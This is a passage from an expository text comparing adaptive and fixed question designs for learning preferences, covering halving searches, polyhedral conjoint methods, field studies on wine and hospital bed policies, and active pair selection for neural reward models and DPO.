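A fixed list also simplifies the statistics. The designer can estimate the precision of the survey before it starts and budget for enough respondents. With adaptive questions, the precision depends on which questions each person gets.

Finally, many people can answer a fixed list at the same time, as they can with a batch. This matters mainly when their answers contribute to one shared reward function. If the learner estimates separate weights for each person, they can each answer their own adaptive sequence at the same time.

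### Finding one weight by halving

Adapting saves the most questions when the learner is searching along a line. Suppose one extra dependent is known to be worth between 0 and 16 extra years of waiting to a respondent, and the learner has to find the right one-year interval. Each question tests a threshold, such as "Would you give the kidney to a patient with one more dependent, or to one who has waited 8 years longer?"

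Suppose a respondent thinks a dependent is worth 2.5 years. They favour the patient who has waited 8 years longer, so the value is below 8. The learner next asks about 4 years, then 2, then 3, and concludes that the value lies between 2 and 3. Each answer halves the range, so four questions are always enough to pick one of 16 intervals.

A fixed design needs 15 questions, one for each boundary between intervals. Without the question about 3 years, a respondent whose value is 2.5 would give the same answers as one whose value is 3.5. With four fixed questions spaced evenly, the learner could only narrow the value to a range 3.2 years wide. The number of questions that halving saves grows quickly with the precision required. For 1,024 intervals, halving takes 10 questions and a fixed design takes 1,023.

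The learner can get most of this saving with very little adaptation. It can first ask about 4, 8 and 12 years in one batch. Once it knows the right quarter, it can ask about the three boundaries inside it. This takes six questions and only one pause to look at the answers.

| Rounds of questions | Questions needed |
|---|---|
| 1 (fixed design) | 15 |
| 2 | 6 |
| 4 (fully adaptive) | 4 |

### Ranking options described by several features

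Jamieson and Nowak prove that a similar saving is possible when a learner has to rank many options. They again place the options on a known map around the respondent's ideal point, now with d features, and assume every answer is correct. They average over all the rankings the map allows, treating each as equally likely.

Their algorithm puts the options in random order and adds them to the ranking one at a time. Before comparing the new option with an earlier one, it checks whether every ideal point that fits the previous answers gives the same result. If so, the algorithm fills in the answer itself, and otherwise it asks.

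The saving comes from how rarely it has to ask. Each answer cuts the map in two, and once k options are in place, the region that could contain the ideal point is usually tiny. Jamieson and Nowak show that a comparison with the next option crosses this region with a probability of at most c/k², where c is proportional to the number of features. There are k such comparisons, so the new option requires about c/k questions on average. The total for n options is then at most about

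c × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n)

which grows like the logarithm of n. Going from 100 options to 200 adds roughly as many questions as going from 50 to 100 did.

This is of the same order as the theoretical minimum, which is about 2d × log₂ n for large n. In simulations with 100 options and between one and 100 features, the algorithm never asked more than twice the minimum number of questions.

Random questions do far worse at this task. A hundred options form 4,950 pairs, and with two features, even 3,500 random comparisons give at most a 50% chance of finding the exact ranking. This is because, as in the halving example, when two rankings differ only in the order of two neighbouring options, only a comparison of those two can tell the rankings apart, and a random selection may well leave that pair out. The theorem covers random questions, but Jamieson and Nowak state that lists chosen deterministically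 in advance have the same problem.

Few people need an exact ranking of a hundred options, and allowing a few mistakes takes far fewer questions. Jamieson and Nowak also show that once a learner has correctly ranked m randomly chosen options, any full ranking that fits both those answers and the map gets a share of all pairs wrong on the order of d/m², where d is the number of features. A fixed design could therefore pick 20 options at random and ask about all 190 pairs among them. With two features, the expected share of wrong pairs would be 0.5% times an unspecified constant. Adapting would still save questions, but the fixed design would no longer need almost all 4,950 pairs.

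### Learning several weights

Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik (2024), in *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries*, ask how many comparisons it takes to learn a weighted sum of m features, assuming the weights are nonnegative and add up to one. They compare active learning, where the learner can construct any pair, with passive learning, where the learner doesn't control which pairs it gets.

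If answers contain no errors, their active algorithm estimates all the weights to within a total distance ε using on the order of

m × log(√m / ε)

questions. It works by halving, applied to one direction at a time. Because the weights add up to one, only m − 1 of them are free. The algorithm cuts the range of plausible weights in the first direction until it is narrow enough, then moves on to the second, and so on. With the four kidney features and a target error of 0.05, exact halving takes five questions in each of three directions, or 15 in total. Reducing the error to 0.025 takes only three more.

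Passive learning can fail completely at the same task. Suppose that in every pair that arrives, one patient has more of every feature, including dependents and years of waiting. A respondent with positive weights always picks that patient, so the answers reveal nothing about the trade-offs, no matter how many are collected. Ge and colleagues describe this as a qualitative gap between passive and active learning.

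That result is weaker evidence against fixed questionnaires than it may seem. A survey designer would never choose such pairs, and the repetitive questionnaire above scores zero on the determinant for much the same reason. The theorem concerns data from an unhelpful source, whereas the designer of a fixed questionnaire picks the pairs.

The gap also depends on the goal. Ge and colleagues show that if answers contain no errors and the learner only has to predict answers to more pairs from the same source, passive learning works with a number of comparisons proportional to m/ε, where ε is the share of wrong predictions, plus a term for the desired confidence. In the extreme example, the learner can predict every answer correctly without knowing any of the weights.

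In the polyhedral method, each question cuts through the centre of the region of plausible weights, at right angles to the region's longest axis, so that the region becomes smaller and rounder. Until recently nobody had proved how quickly it shrinks. Wei, Liu and Xu (2026), in *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility and Univariate Nonlinear Utility*, prove a rate for a modified version that makes one cut in each direction per round, with all the cuts in a round at right angles to one another. If respondents never make a mistake, the width of the region falls by at least a constant proportion every round, so the number of questions again grows only with the logarithm of the precision. In their experiments with weighted sums, the modified version converged about as fast as the original.

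### How wrong answers reduce the saving

Suppose each answer in the halving example is wrong with probability 0.1. Each answer then provides at most 1 − h(0.1) = 0.53 bits, where h is binary entropy. Identifying one of 16 intervals requires 4 bits, so the learner needs at least 4 / 0.53, or about 7.5, questions, however it chooses them.

Plain halving does badly with these errors because a single wrong answer permanently sends the search into the wrong half, and all four answers are correct only 66% of the time. Toubia and colleagues report the same weakness in the early polyhedral method for choice questions, where one mistaken choice permanently excluded the true weights. In early tests, adaptive questions improved accuracy when respondents made small errors but not when they made large ones. Later versions instead lower the probability of weights that conflict with a choice.

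A simple remedy is to ask each question three times and take the majority answer. This takes 12 questions and finds the right interval 89% of the time, if the errors are independent. Asking the 15 fixed questions once each finds it about 74% of the time. The fixed questions give some protection against errors, since a respondent who says that a dependent is worth more than 11 years but less than 3, 4 and 5 has probably made a mistake at 11. Adapting is still better here, but it saves only 3 of the 15 questions instead of 11.

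The loss is greater when errors are more common on close questions, as the logistic answer model predicts, because the halving search moves toward the point where the respondent is indifferent. Suppose again that a dependent is worth 0.5 points and a year of waiting 0.2. The search asks this respondent about 8, 4, 2 and 3 years, and under the model their chances of answering correctly are 75%, 57%, 52% and 52%. All four answers are right only 12% of the time, compared with 6% for picking an interval at random.

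Ge and colleagues handle errors by repeating each question on the order of

1 / (p − ½)²

times, where p is the chance of a correct answer at the precision the learner wants. For the questions about 2 and 3 years, p is 52.5%, so this comes to about 1,600 repeats per question. Raising the stakes helps. Asking about five dependents against 10 or 15 years tests the same two thresholds, but the respondent now answers correctly 62% of the time, and the figure falls to about 67. There is a limit to this, since patients with 20 dependents don't exist.

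Under this formula, the number of answers also grows faster with precision. Close to indifference, halving the target error roughly halves p − ½, so the number of repeats quadruples. An earlier result by Zhu and colleagues, cited by Ge and colleagues, gives the same growth for passive learning under the logistic model, provided that the pairs vary enough in every feature. To double its precision, an active learner needs only a few more questions when the answers contain no errors, but with logistic errors both active and passive learners need about four times as many answers, at least according to these bounds. These are upper bounds, so a better active method might need fewer answers, but the exponential saving in the halving example doesn't carry over.

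Errors can even make passive learning easier, because their frequency indicates how far apart two options are in value. Pairs in which one patient is better on every feature then become informative, provided the logistic model describes the errors correctly.

Repeating a question works if a person's mistakes are independent each time, but Jamieson and Nowak point out that a person may well repeat the same wrong answer, and then no amount of repetition helps. They propose comparing options i and j indirectly. The learner picks several options k that probably lie between them, asks the person to compare i with k and k with j for each one, and takes a vote.

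They tried this on people's similarity judgments of 100 sounds, using a map with two or three features to rank the sounds by how similar they were to a given one. With two features, the learner needed 14.5% of all the comparisons, or about 700, which is about thirty times the theoretical minimum of 24 for error-free answers. Its rankings disagreed with people's judgments on 31% of pairs, compared with 23% for the rankings given by the map itself.

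### When the available questions don't split the possibilities

Halving also needs questions that divide the remaining possibilities fairly evenly. Suppose again that there are 16 possible sets of weights, but each available question only separates one of them from the other 15. In the worst case, the learner then needs 15 questions whether or not it adapts. Adapting helps only by letting the learner stop once it finds the right set, which brings the average down to about eight.

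Jamieson and Nowak show that this can happen in ranking. With two or more features, some arrangements of n options contain a ranking with n − 1 neighbours, each of which differs from it in a single comparison. To confirm that ranking, the learner has to rule out every neighbour separately. For a hundred options, this takes at least 99 questions, while counting the possible rankings gives a minimum of 24. Jamieson and Nowak consider such arrangements untypical, so they prove their main result for the average case.

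Ge and colleagues note that the exponential saving for a single threshold doesn't extend in general to cuts through a space with several dimensions. Their algorithm avoids this problem by constructing whatever pair it needs, but a constructed pair may include an option that nobody could offer. A learner limited to a pool of existing options may not find a pair that cuts the region in the right place.

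### Questions are not the same as effort

All these bounds give every question equal weight, however hard it is to answer. But adaptive questions become harder as the search narrows, and people in the kidney studies took longer over close choices. Questions at most of the 15 fixed thresholds are easier. For example, someone who thinks a dependent is worth 2.5 years can easily answer a question about 14 years.

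A paper form can also reduce the effort by listing the 15 thresholds in order, so that the respondent only has to mark the point where they would switch from one patient to the other. That single mark answers all 15 comparisons. This works for only one trade-off at a time, because thresholds for several features don't fall into a single order.

Adaptive questioning may also add waiting time. If each adaptive question takes 20 seconds to compute and 10 seconds to answer, four of them take two minutes, the same time as fifteen fixed questions at 8 seconds each.

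## Adaptive and fixed questions tested on people

Proofs and simulations require assumptions about how often people make mistakes and how much their preferences differ. Market researchers have tested some of these assumptions on real respondents, mostly through conjoint analysis.

In a conjoint survey, each product feature has a few levels. A survey about wine might include four closures, four regions and four price ranges. A level's partworth is the amount it adds to the product's value. Partworths are the weights in a weighted sum, with a separate weight for each level.

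Price is usually one of the features, so partworths can also be converted into money. Suppose that for one respondent, raising a wine's price by $10 lowers its score by 6 points, and using a cork instead of a screw cap adds 3 points. The cork is then worth about $5 to that person.

In choice-based conjoint analysis, respondents pick the product they like best, often from a set of four. Supporters argue that this format resembles shopping and therefore gives more accurate answers. In another format, respondents compare two products and state how strongly they prefer one.

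Nobody knows a real person's true partworths, so researchers can't check estimates against them as they can in simulations. They instead use the estimated partworths to predict something the respondent does later, such as answering extra questions or choosing a product to keep.

### The polyhedral method, cut by cut

The polyhedral method is named for the polyhedron, or flat-sided shape, that remains after each answer rules out the partworths that conflict with it.

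Suppose (with invented numbers) that a phone pocket on a laptop bag is worth between $0 and $40 to a respondent, and a padded handle between $0 and $20. On a graph, the plausible values fill a rectangle 40 wide and 20 high. The method then goes through these steps:

1. Find the centre of the region. Here the pocket is worth $20 and the handle $10, and this serves as the working estimate.
2. Find the longest axis. It runs along the width of the rectangle, because the pocket's value is the more uncertain of the two.
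3. Take the two ends of that axis. One stands for a respondent who would pay nothing for the pocket, the other for a respondent who would pay $40.
4. Find a bag that suits each of them. The first gets a bag without a pocket at $20 off, and the second gets a bag with a pocket at full price.
5. Ask the respondent to choose, and keep the half of the rectangle that fits the answer.

If the respondent picks the bag with the pocket, the pocket's value must lie between $20 and $40. The rectangle becomes a square with sides of 20, and the working estimate of the pocket's value moves to $30.

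Cutting across the rectangle's longest axis asks about what the learner is least sure of. A question that compared the handle with a $10 discount would also have halved the rectangle, but it would have left a strip 40 wide and 10 high, with the pocket still worth anything from $0 to $40.

For the fourth step, Toubia, Hauser and Simester, in *Polyhedral Methods for Adaptive Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis* (2004), borrow the idea of a shopper with a budget. The algorithm chooses the product features z that solve

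maximise z · u, subject to z · c ≤ M

Here u is the set of partworths at one end of the axis, c is the central estimate, and M is a randomly drawn limit on the total worth of a product's features under c. Both products come close to this limit, so they look about equally good under the central estimate. In the example, the pocket and the $20 discount are each worth 20 under c.

Toubia and his co-authors expected these questions to cause little fatigue, because a question that is balanced for the learner is rarely a near-tie for the respondent. But their argument weakens as the survey goes on. Once three answers have narrowed the pocket's value to a $5 range, the next question about it will be within $2.50 of a tie for every respondent.

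Finding the exact longest line through a polyhedron takes far too long when there are many features, because the computer would have to check the distance between every pair of corners. The method instead approximates the polyhedron with an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere, whose axes are quick to compute. The ellipsoid is centred on the polyhedron's analytic centre, the point with the greatest geometric mean distance from its sides.

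The method also works with four products per question, building one for each end of the two longest axes. A respondent who picks one product prefers it to the other three, so each answer makes up to three cuts and ideally leaves a quarter of the region.

### Laptop bags and real money

Toubia, Simester and colleagues (2003) developed an earlier version in *Fast Polyhedral Adaptive Conjoint Estimation*, which asked respondents which option they preferred and by how much. These answers give the learner much more information. If a respondent prefers the bag with the pocket by $8, the pocket is worth about $28 to them, which reduces the rectangle to a thin slice. After enough questions, small errors in the answers leave no set of partworths that fits every answer, so the learner has to switch to another way of choosing questions.

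In simulations with few questions, adaptive questions did best or tied for best in every setting. With many questions, D-efficient fixed designs did better in some settings, probably because a long fixed questionnaire eventually covers every trade-off, so adapting the questions helps less.

The researchers randomly assigned each of the field test's 330 respondents to one method of choosing questions, then gave them a choice among five laptop bags with $100 of real money involved. They also checked the predictions with extra comparison questions. *Probabilistic Polyhedral Methods for Adaptive Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis* (Toubia, Hauser and Garcia, 2007) reports that polyhedral methods predict real respondents' behaviour well when the questions ask for strength of preference.

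Random assignment and a real product make this a stronger test than a survey checked only against its own answers. But it is weak evidence about plain choices. A respondent who overstates a preference by $5 shifts the estimate somewhat, whereas one who clicks on the wrong bag can rule out the true partworths.

### Simulated shoppers who only choose

When the researchers moved to plain choices in 2004, they again started with simulations. Each simulated respondent answered 16 questions, choosing each time among four products described by four features with four levels each. The researchers varied how accurately respondents answered and how much preferences differed between respondents.

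They compared the polyhedral method with random selection and two fixed designs, one orthogonal and one customised. The customised design adjusts an orthogonal one so that its products should be close in value for the average person in a pretest.

The table shows the error in the estimated partworths, where 0.5 means the typical error is half the size of an average partworth. The estimates come from hierarchical Bayes, a method that fits all respondents together and pulls each person's estimate towards the rest of the group.

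| Respondents | Polyhedral | Random | Orthogonal | Customised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate, varied preferences | 0.570 | 0.595 | 0.815 | 0.611 |
| Accurate, similar preferences | 0.418 | 0.446 | 0.692 | 0.769 |
| Error-prone, varied preferences | 0.928 | 0.892 | 0.904 | 0.883 |
| Error-prone, similar preferences | 1.033 | 1.027 | 0.964 | 1.018 |

Adaptive questions worked best when respondents answered accurately. When respondents made many errors, the polyhedral method had the highest error in both rows, although some of those differences were not statistically significant. Toubia and colleagues concluded that it may be best not to customise questions for error-prone respondents.

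With accurate respondents, the polyhedral method cut the error by 30% to 40% compared with the orthogonal design, but only by 4% to 6% compared with random selection. A study that used only the orthogonal design as its baseline would therefore have made adaptation look much more valuable than one that used only random selection.

The researchers were surprised that random questions did so well, and they suggest two reasons. Orthogonal designs are optimal only if respondents have no preferences, so they become less efficient as preferences get stronger. Random selection also gives every respondent a different questionnaire, and combining these with hierarchical Bayes can reveal more about the group.

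The second reason suggests that adaptation matters more when the learner can't use other people's answers, and the simulations support this. When the researchers estimated each person's partworths from that person's answers alone, by taking the analytic centre, the polyhedral method had about a third less error than random selection in both accurate groups.

Neither baseline is consistently better, though. In the 2007 simulations, random selection did worse than the orthogonal design in all four settings. One difference is that each respondent in these later simulations answered eight questions drawn at random from the 16 in the orthogonal design, so respondents no longer all saw the same ones.

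### A business school redesigns its programme

The first choice-based application with real respondents came from a business school that wanted to redesign its 12-month executive programme. In an online survey of what potential students wanted, 354 respondents each answered 12 questions. Each question showed four programmes that differed on eight features, including format, tuition and the mix of classmates.

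The school required a single method for everyone, so the study had no fixed or random questions for comparison. It could still check whether the questions were balanced, meaning that each of the four programmes was equally likely to be chosen. If they were, the partworths estimated after six questions should predict all six earlier choices and a quarter of the six still to come, which is 7.5 out of 12, or 62.5%. The observed figures followed this pattern almost exactly throughout the survey.

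This shows that the algorithm worked as designed, but not that it learned what the students wanted. Every polyhedral question divides the remaining region of possible partworths, so some set of partworths always fits the answers. Partworths estimated from random clicks would also fit the earlier choices perfectly and match a quarter of the later ones.

The survey gave a rough idea of how accurate real respondents are. The students averaged 1.5 on the scale used in the simulations, where the error-prone group had a value of 0.5 and the accurate group 3.0. Real people therefore seem to fall between the group that adaptation helped and the group it did not, and only a direct comparison could show whether adaptation would help them.

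### When an early mistake is permanent

The simulated losses probably occur because an early mistake affects all the later questions. Suppose the pocket is worth $25 to a respondent, who accidentally clicks on the bag without one. The method discards every value above $20. It then asks about the pocket at $10, $15 and $17.50, and the respondent chooses the pocket each time. The estimate approaches $20 but can never pass it, so the method uses several questions to search a range that doesn't include the true value.

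Toubia and colleagues dealt with this in 2007 by making each cut less final. Their version assumes that a respondent picks the best product with a fixed probability, and otherwise picks one of the others by chance. After an answer, the new belief is a mixture:

new belief = α × (old belief, limited to the side that fits the answer) + (1 − α) × old belief

The number α depends on the respondent's accuracy. With two products and a respondent who is right 80% of the time, α is 0.6. After the accidental click, the learner then assigns 80% probability to values below $20 and 20% to values above it. The earlier version would have assigned 100% and 0%.

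The central estimate is now also a mixture, 0.6 × $10 + 0.4 × $20 = $14, so the next question about the pocket would use a price near $14. If the respondent chooses the pocket this time, the probability that it is worth more than $20 rises from 20% to about 34%. The learner can recover from the mistake after a few more answers.

The number of shapes in the mixture doubles with every question, because the learner considers that each answer may be either informative or a slip. Ten questions give 1,024 combinations, and 16 give 65,536. In the field, the software handled the most probable combinations first and stopped after one second, so respondents hardly had to wait.

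A fixed error rate is a crude assumption, because people make more mistakes when options are close in value. To test it, the simulations used respondents whose errors followed the usual logistic pattern. With the same prior information, the new version had significantly lower error than the old one in nine of 16 comparisons and was never significantly worse. The result hardly changed when the assumed error rate was somewhat wrong.

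### Corks, screw caps and 2,255 wine drinkers

Several American wineries and a maker of wine closures wanted to know whether customers would accept screw caps on good wine. They let the researchers run the survey as an experiment, the first to test whether choice-based polyhedral questions predict people's choices.

The 2,255 participants subscribed to wine newsletters in the United States, Australia and New Zealand. Each answered ten adaptive questions and ten fixed questions about wines with five features. The order of the two sets varied between people, and unrelated questions separated them to clear participants' memory. Because each person answered both sets, differences between people did not add noise to the comparison, as they did in the laptop-bag study.

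At the end, participants ranked six cases of wine and entered a lottery with a 1 in 200 chance of winning a case worth $100. They would receive their first choice if it was available, so they had a reason to rank the cases honestly. (Legal restrictions kept the Australians out of the lottery, so their ranking was hypothetical.)

The researchers paired methods that needed the same amount of preparation. The original polyhedral method and the orthogonal design needed no pretest, while the error-tolerant version and the customised design used results from 66 earlier respondents. The table gives the average correlation between the predicted and actual rankings of the six cases, where 1 is a perfect prediction.

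| Comparison | Participants | Adaptive | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original polyhedral against orthogonal | Australia | 0.492 | 0.445 |
| | New Zealand | 0.429 | 0.405 |
| Error-tolerant polyhedral against customised | Australia | 0.498 | 0.470 |
| | New Zealand | 0.457 | 0.411 |
| | First US group | 0.373 | 0.385 |
| | Second US group | 0.282 | 0.270 |

Adaptive questions predicted better in five of the six rows, but the gains are small and the statistical support is modest. Across all participants, the first comparison reached p < 0.07 and the second p < 0.06, both just missing the usual 0.05 threshold. The error-tolerant version did clearly better in Australia and New Zealand combined (p < 0.02), but in the United States the average correlations were almost equal (0.300 and 0.293). Toubia and his co-authors claim only that the new methods "show promise", which seems right.

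The American rankings were also the hardest to predict with any method. If those participants answered less carefully, the lack of gain from adaptive questions would fit the 2004 simulations, in which adaptation stopped helping once errors became common. But the newsletters may have attracted different kinds of readers, and the researchers warn against drawing conclusions about countries.

The choice of method for estimating partworths made more difference than the choice of questions. Hierarchical Bayes reached an average correlation of 0.411 across the questionnaires, compared with 0.350 for the original analytic centre method. This difference of 0.061 is larger than any difference between adaptive and fixed questions in the table. A survey team with a weak estimation method could probably gain more by replacing it than by making its questions adaptive.

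It remains uncertain whether allowing for errors helps with real respondents. Because of a programming mistake, 204 Australians answered both polyhedral versions, so the researchers could compare the two. The error-tolerant version predicted better, but the group was too small for the difference to be statistically significant.

The choice of questions did affect the estimated market share. Based on answers to the fixed questions, screw caps with a $10 discount would capture 44.3% of the American market for higher-priced wine, compared with 39.8% based on answers to the adaptive questions (p < 0.03). The study had no sales data to show which estimate was closer, and the two methods predicted American rankings about equally well, so there is little reason to trust one estimate over the other.

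### Choosing a policy for scarce hospital beds

In *Deploying a Robust Active Preference Elicitation Algorithm on MTurk*, Johnston, Blessenohl and colleagues (2023) tested the adaptive method of Vayanos and colleagues, which picks questions to make the final recommendation as good as possible in the worst case. They asked people which method had given them the better recommendation, whereas the conjoint studies judged questions by how well they predicted choices.

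The options were 25 policies for deciding which COVID-19 patients get a critical care bed when beds are scarce. Each policy ranks patients by age and days waited. Johnston and colleagues generated the policies at random and simulated their results with British data from April to July 2020. They described each policy by the life-years it would save, the overall survival rate, and the chances of survival and of getting a bed in each of six age groups. The algorithm also used two measures of inequality between the age groups, which participants did not see because the measures are hard to interpret.

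Participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk and received $2.50. They imagined working in a hospital in May 2020, before vaccines were available, and answered 21 questions:

- ten chosen by the robust method
- ten chosen at random
- a final choice between the policies that the two sets of answers led to

Participants saw the sets in random order. Between the sets, they solved three short puzzles, which served to clear their memory and detect automated accounts. For every question, they could also say they were indifferent.

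The robust method chose questions based on the participant's earlier answers. Each question had three possible answers, which gives 29,523 possible sequences of one to nine answers. The team computed the next question for every sequence before the survey, so the software only had to look it up and participants did not have to wait.

The team recruited 250 people and kept 193 in the analysis. It removed repeat attempts, nonsensical puzzle answers and one person who took over an hour. It also removed people who answered the first question in under 15 seconds or the others in under three seconds on average, and people who claimed to prefer one of two identical policies in the final question. The main result stayed significant when the team raised the minimum times to 30 and five seconds.

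In the final question, 38 people were indifferent, in some cases because both methods had recommended the same policy. Of the other 155, 94 chose the robust method's policy and 61 chose the policy recommended after random questions. Johnston and colleagues describe this as outperforming random questions by 21%, because the 33-vote margin is 21% of 155. The 21% doesn't measure how much better the recommended policies were. It is clearer to say that 61% of those with a preference chose the robust method's policy, where 50% would indicate no difference.

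If the methods were equally good, a margin this large would arise by chance about 1% of the time (χ² = 6.61). With 155 people, the true share could plausibly be between 53% and 68%. Mistakes in the final answer would make the observed share too low. In the second kidney study, participants departed from their usual choice on divisive pairs roughly 13% of the time. If people misjudged this comparison as often, the true share would be nearer 64%.

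The researchers found no significant effect of which set of questions came first (p = 0.43) or of which side of the screen showed the robust method's policy (p = 0.14). They also compared the worst-case value that each recommendation guaranteed, where higher is better. This value averaged 0.60 for the robust method and 0.52 for random questions (p < 0.001). This is weaker evidence than the vote, because the guarantee depends on the robust method's own model of the respondent, and the method's questions are meant to raise it.

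The design may have favoured the robust method, because both recommendations used the same cautious rule, which picks the policy with the best worst case. Answers to random questions might have led to better recommendations under a rule that picks the policy with the best average.

People seemed to need questions tailored to them. Of the 193 participants, 128 gave the robust method a sequence of answers that nobody else gave, and their final choices were spread over many policies. The participants were not typical of the people who would set such a policy, though. Most were under 40, and only about half reported working in healthcare.

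The final vote also can't show whether either policy was the person's favourite among the 25. To find that out, the researchers would have had to collect each participant's complete preferences, which takes participants a lot of time. Johnston and colleagues describe an earlier study by Braziunas and Boutilier that did something like this with 40 people and 100 apartments.

Most importantly, the trial did not include a carefully designed fixed questionnaire. Its random questions were neither adaptive nor carefully chosen, so the 94 to 61 result combines the benefit of good questions with the benefit of adapting them. Simulations by Vayanos and colleagues suggest that the benefit of good questions alone could be large. The wine study compared adaptive questions with carefully designed fixed ones, but it left out random selection because the researchers considered it a weaker alternative.

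### What the studies recorded about time and effort

The wine and COVID-19 studies gave each method ten questions, so their results don't allow for any difference in effort between the two sets.

Johnston and colleagues recorded how long each answer took, but used the times only to remove inattentive participants and did not report them separately for robust and random questions. The whole questionnaire took 6.5 minutes on average, including the instructions and the puzzles, which leaves less than 19 seconds per comparison. Each comparison showed 14 results for each of two policies, so participants can't have weighed all 28 numbers very carefully.

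The business school survey offers a little evidence that people tolerate adaptive questions. Toubia and colleagues saw no sign of fatigue, and 95% of those who began the choice questions finished them. But everyone answered the same kind of questions, and pretests had already shown that 12 questions was a comfortable length. The wine study reported neither answer times nor difficulty ratings for its two sets.

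If adaptive questions took 25% longer to answer, ten of them would take as long as twelve or thirteen fixed ones, and the extra fixed answers might offset gains from adaptive questions as small as those in the wine study. A study could test this directly by giving each method the same amount of time, as Zintgraf and colleagues did when they compared question formats.

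## Choosing comparisons for neural reward models and language models

The surveys described so far estimate at most a few dozen weights per person. A reward model for text can have billions of parameters, too many for a learner to keep an exact belief about.

### Several networks in place of an exact belief

Bayes' rule applies to a neural network in principle, but using it takes too much memory and computation. Bıyık and Sadigh store their belief as 1,000 sets of weights with a few numbers in each. A thousand versions of a 4-billion-parameter network would fill about 8 terabytes, at two bytes per parameter. The learner would also have to run all the recorded comparisons through the network at every step of the random walk that draws those versions, and the walk would need a vast number of steps to explore so many dimensions.

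Researchers instead train a handful of networks, called an ensemble, on the same answers. Each network starts from different random parameters or trains on a different random sample of the answers. The networks tend to agree on pairs that resemble the ones the teacher has already compared, because those answers constrain all of them. Their predictions can differ on unfamiliar pairs, so disagreement indicates which preferences the learner can't yet predict reliably.

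Suppose three networks give the left-hand option a 90%, 50% and 10% chance of winning in one pair, and all three give it 50% in another. The average prediction is 50% for both pairs, but the standard deviation is 33 percentage points for the first and zero for the second. A learner that looks for disagreement asks about the first pair, which is also the one it would choose if it could calculate information gain.

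An ensemble only roughly approximates a belief over reward functions. A few networks can't represent every plausible reward function, and networks with the same design and data can all make the same wrong prediction with high confidence.

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) reduces the computation an ensemble needs by sharing most of the network. A fixed 4-billion-parameter model turns each piece of text into a list of numbers. Several small networks, called heads, each turn that list into a reward, and only the heads learn from new answers. Two penalties during training keep the disagreement between heads meaningful. A head could add ten points to every reward without changing any of its predictions, so one penalty keeps rewards close to zero. The other, which weakens as training goes on, keeps each head close to its own random starting point so that the heads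 don't all converge on the same function.

### Early tests with simulated robots and games

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained simulated robots and Atari-playing agents on people's comparisons. Their reward model was an ensemble of neural networks. People watched pairs of clips lasting one or two seconds and picked the better one. The ensemble learned from their answers while the agent trained to get high scores from the ensemble. To choose new questions, the learner drew many pairs of clips and asked about those on which the networks' predictions varied most.

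The researchers then changed one part of the method at a time, with a computer answering the comparisons according to the task's true reward. Choosing comparisons at random instead of by disagreement did not reliably worsen performance. In some tasks, choosing by disagreement seemed to hurt it.

Asking all the questions at the start of training did much more damage. As an agent improves, it does things that no early clip showed, and the reward model has no basis for scoring them. In the tennis-like game Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, which led to endless rallies. Keeping the questions up to date with the agent's behaviour therefore mattered more than picking the best pair each time. Even random questions about recent clips are partly adaptive, because earlier answers shaped the behaviour in those clips.

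Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) compared selection rules more systematically in *B-Pref*, a benchmark with simulated teachers who make mistakes, skip questions or give too much weight to the end of a clip. Choosing questions by ensemble disagreement or predictive uncertainty worked better than choosing them at random. Rules that spread the questions over varied behaviour did no better than random selection and took longer to compute. In Hejna and Sadigh's later experiments, however, disagreement improved results on some tasks and hardly affected others, which suggests that its benefit depends on the task.

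### The loop for a language model

With a language model, one round of learning from comparisons usually goes like this:

1. Take a prompt, such as a user's question.
2. Generate several candidate answers, either with the model in training or with other models.
3. Pick two of them.
4. Ask a teacher or an LLM judge which one is better.
5. Use the label to update the reward model, the language model or both.

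The learner can be selective about the prompts, about which models write the answers, and about which two answers to compare.

Many recent studies skip the separate reward model and train the language model directly on comparisons, using direct preference optimisation (DPO). A language model assigns a probability to every possible answer. DPO treats the change in that probability since the start of training as a reward:

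reward = β × [log(probability now) − log(probability at the start)]

The constant β, often 0.1, controls how close the language model stays to its starting point. DPO puts the two rewards into the logistic answer model and adjusts the language model to raise the recorded winner's predicted probability of winning.

For example, suppose training has multiplied the winner's probability by about 148 and divided the loser's by the same amount. Each natural logarithm has changed by 5, in opposite directions, so the difference in reward is 0.1 × 10 = 1, and the model gives the winner a 73% chance of being preferred. The size of the next update is proportional to the remaining 27%. If the model already gave the winner a 99% chance, the same comparison would hardly change the model.

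In DPO, each comparison is both evidence about what the teacher values and a training example for the language model. The scoring rules in earlier sections measure only how good the evidence is, so they may select pairs that are poor training examples.

### Thirty models and nine ways to pick a pair

Melikidze and colleagues tested which pairs work best. They took about 60,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset, and had 30 open-weight models answer each one. The models came from 12 families and ranged from 0.5 billion to 671 billion parameters. For every answer, the ensemble estimated a reward with an upper and a lower bound:

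bounds = average reward of the heads ± c × their standard deviation

The constant c sets how cautious the bounds are. After every 64 prompts, the ensemble trained on the new labels.

Here is an example with invented numbers and only four answers:

| Answer | Lower bound | Estimated reward | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| B | 1.4 | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| C | −1.5 | 0.0 | 1.5 |
| D | −2.4 | −2.0 | −1.6 |

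Five selection rules use these bounds:

- InfoMax picks the pair whose result is most uncertain. B's chance of beating C is somewhere between 48% and 98%, the widest range of any pair, so it picks B and C.
- Double Thompson sampling (DTS) draws a random reward for each answer between its bounds and takes the highest. It then draws again until a different answer comes top. It picks A and B.
- MaxMinLCB picks the answer with the best worst-case chance against every rival, then the rival most likely to beat it. It also picks A and B.
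- Double reversed Thompson sampling (DRTS) takes the highest answer from one random draw and the lowest from another. It always picks D, along with A about 74% of the time and B otherwise.
- DeltaUCB picks the pair in which one answer has the highest optimistic chance of winning. A could beat D with a probability of 99%, so it picks A and D.

InfoMax, DTS and MaxMinLCB come from research on finding the best of many options through comparisons. Melikidze and colleagues designed DRTS and DeltaUCB to find pairs with a large difference in quality.

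Four simpler rules served as baselines. Random selection draws two answers at random. MaxMin has the judge score all 30 answers and pairs the best with the worst. The original UltraFeedback procedure scores four random answers and pairs the best with one of the other three. DeltaQwen pairs an answer from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with one from a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model and treats the larger model's answer as better, so it needs no labels.

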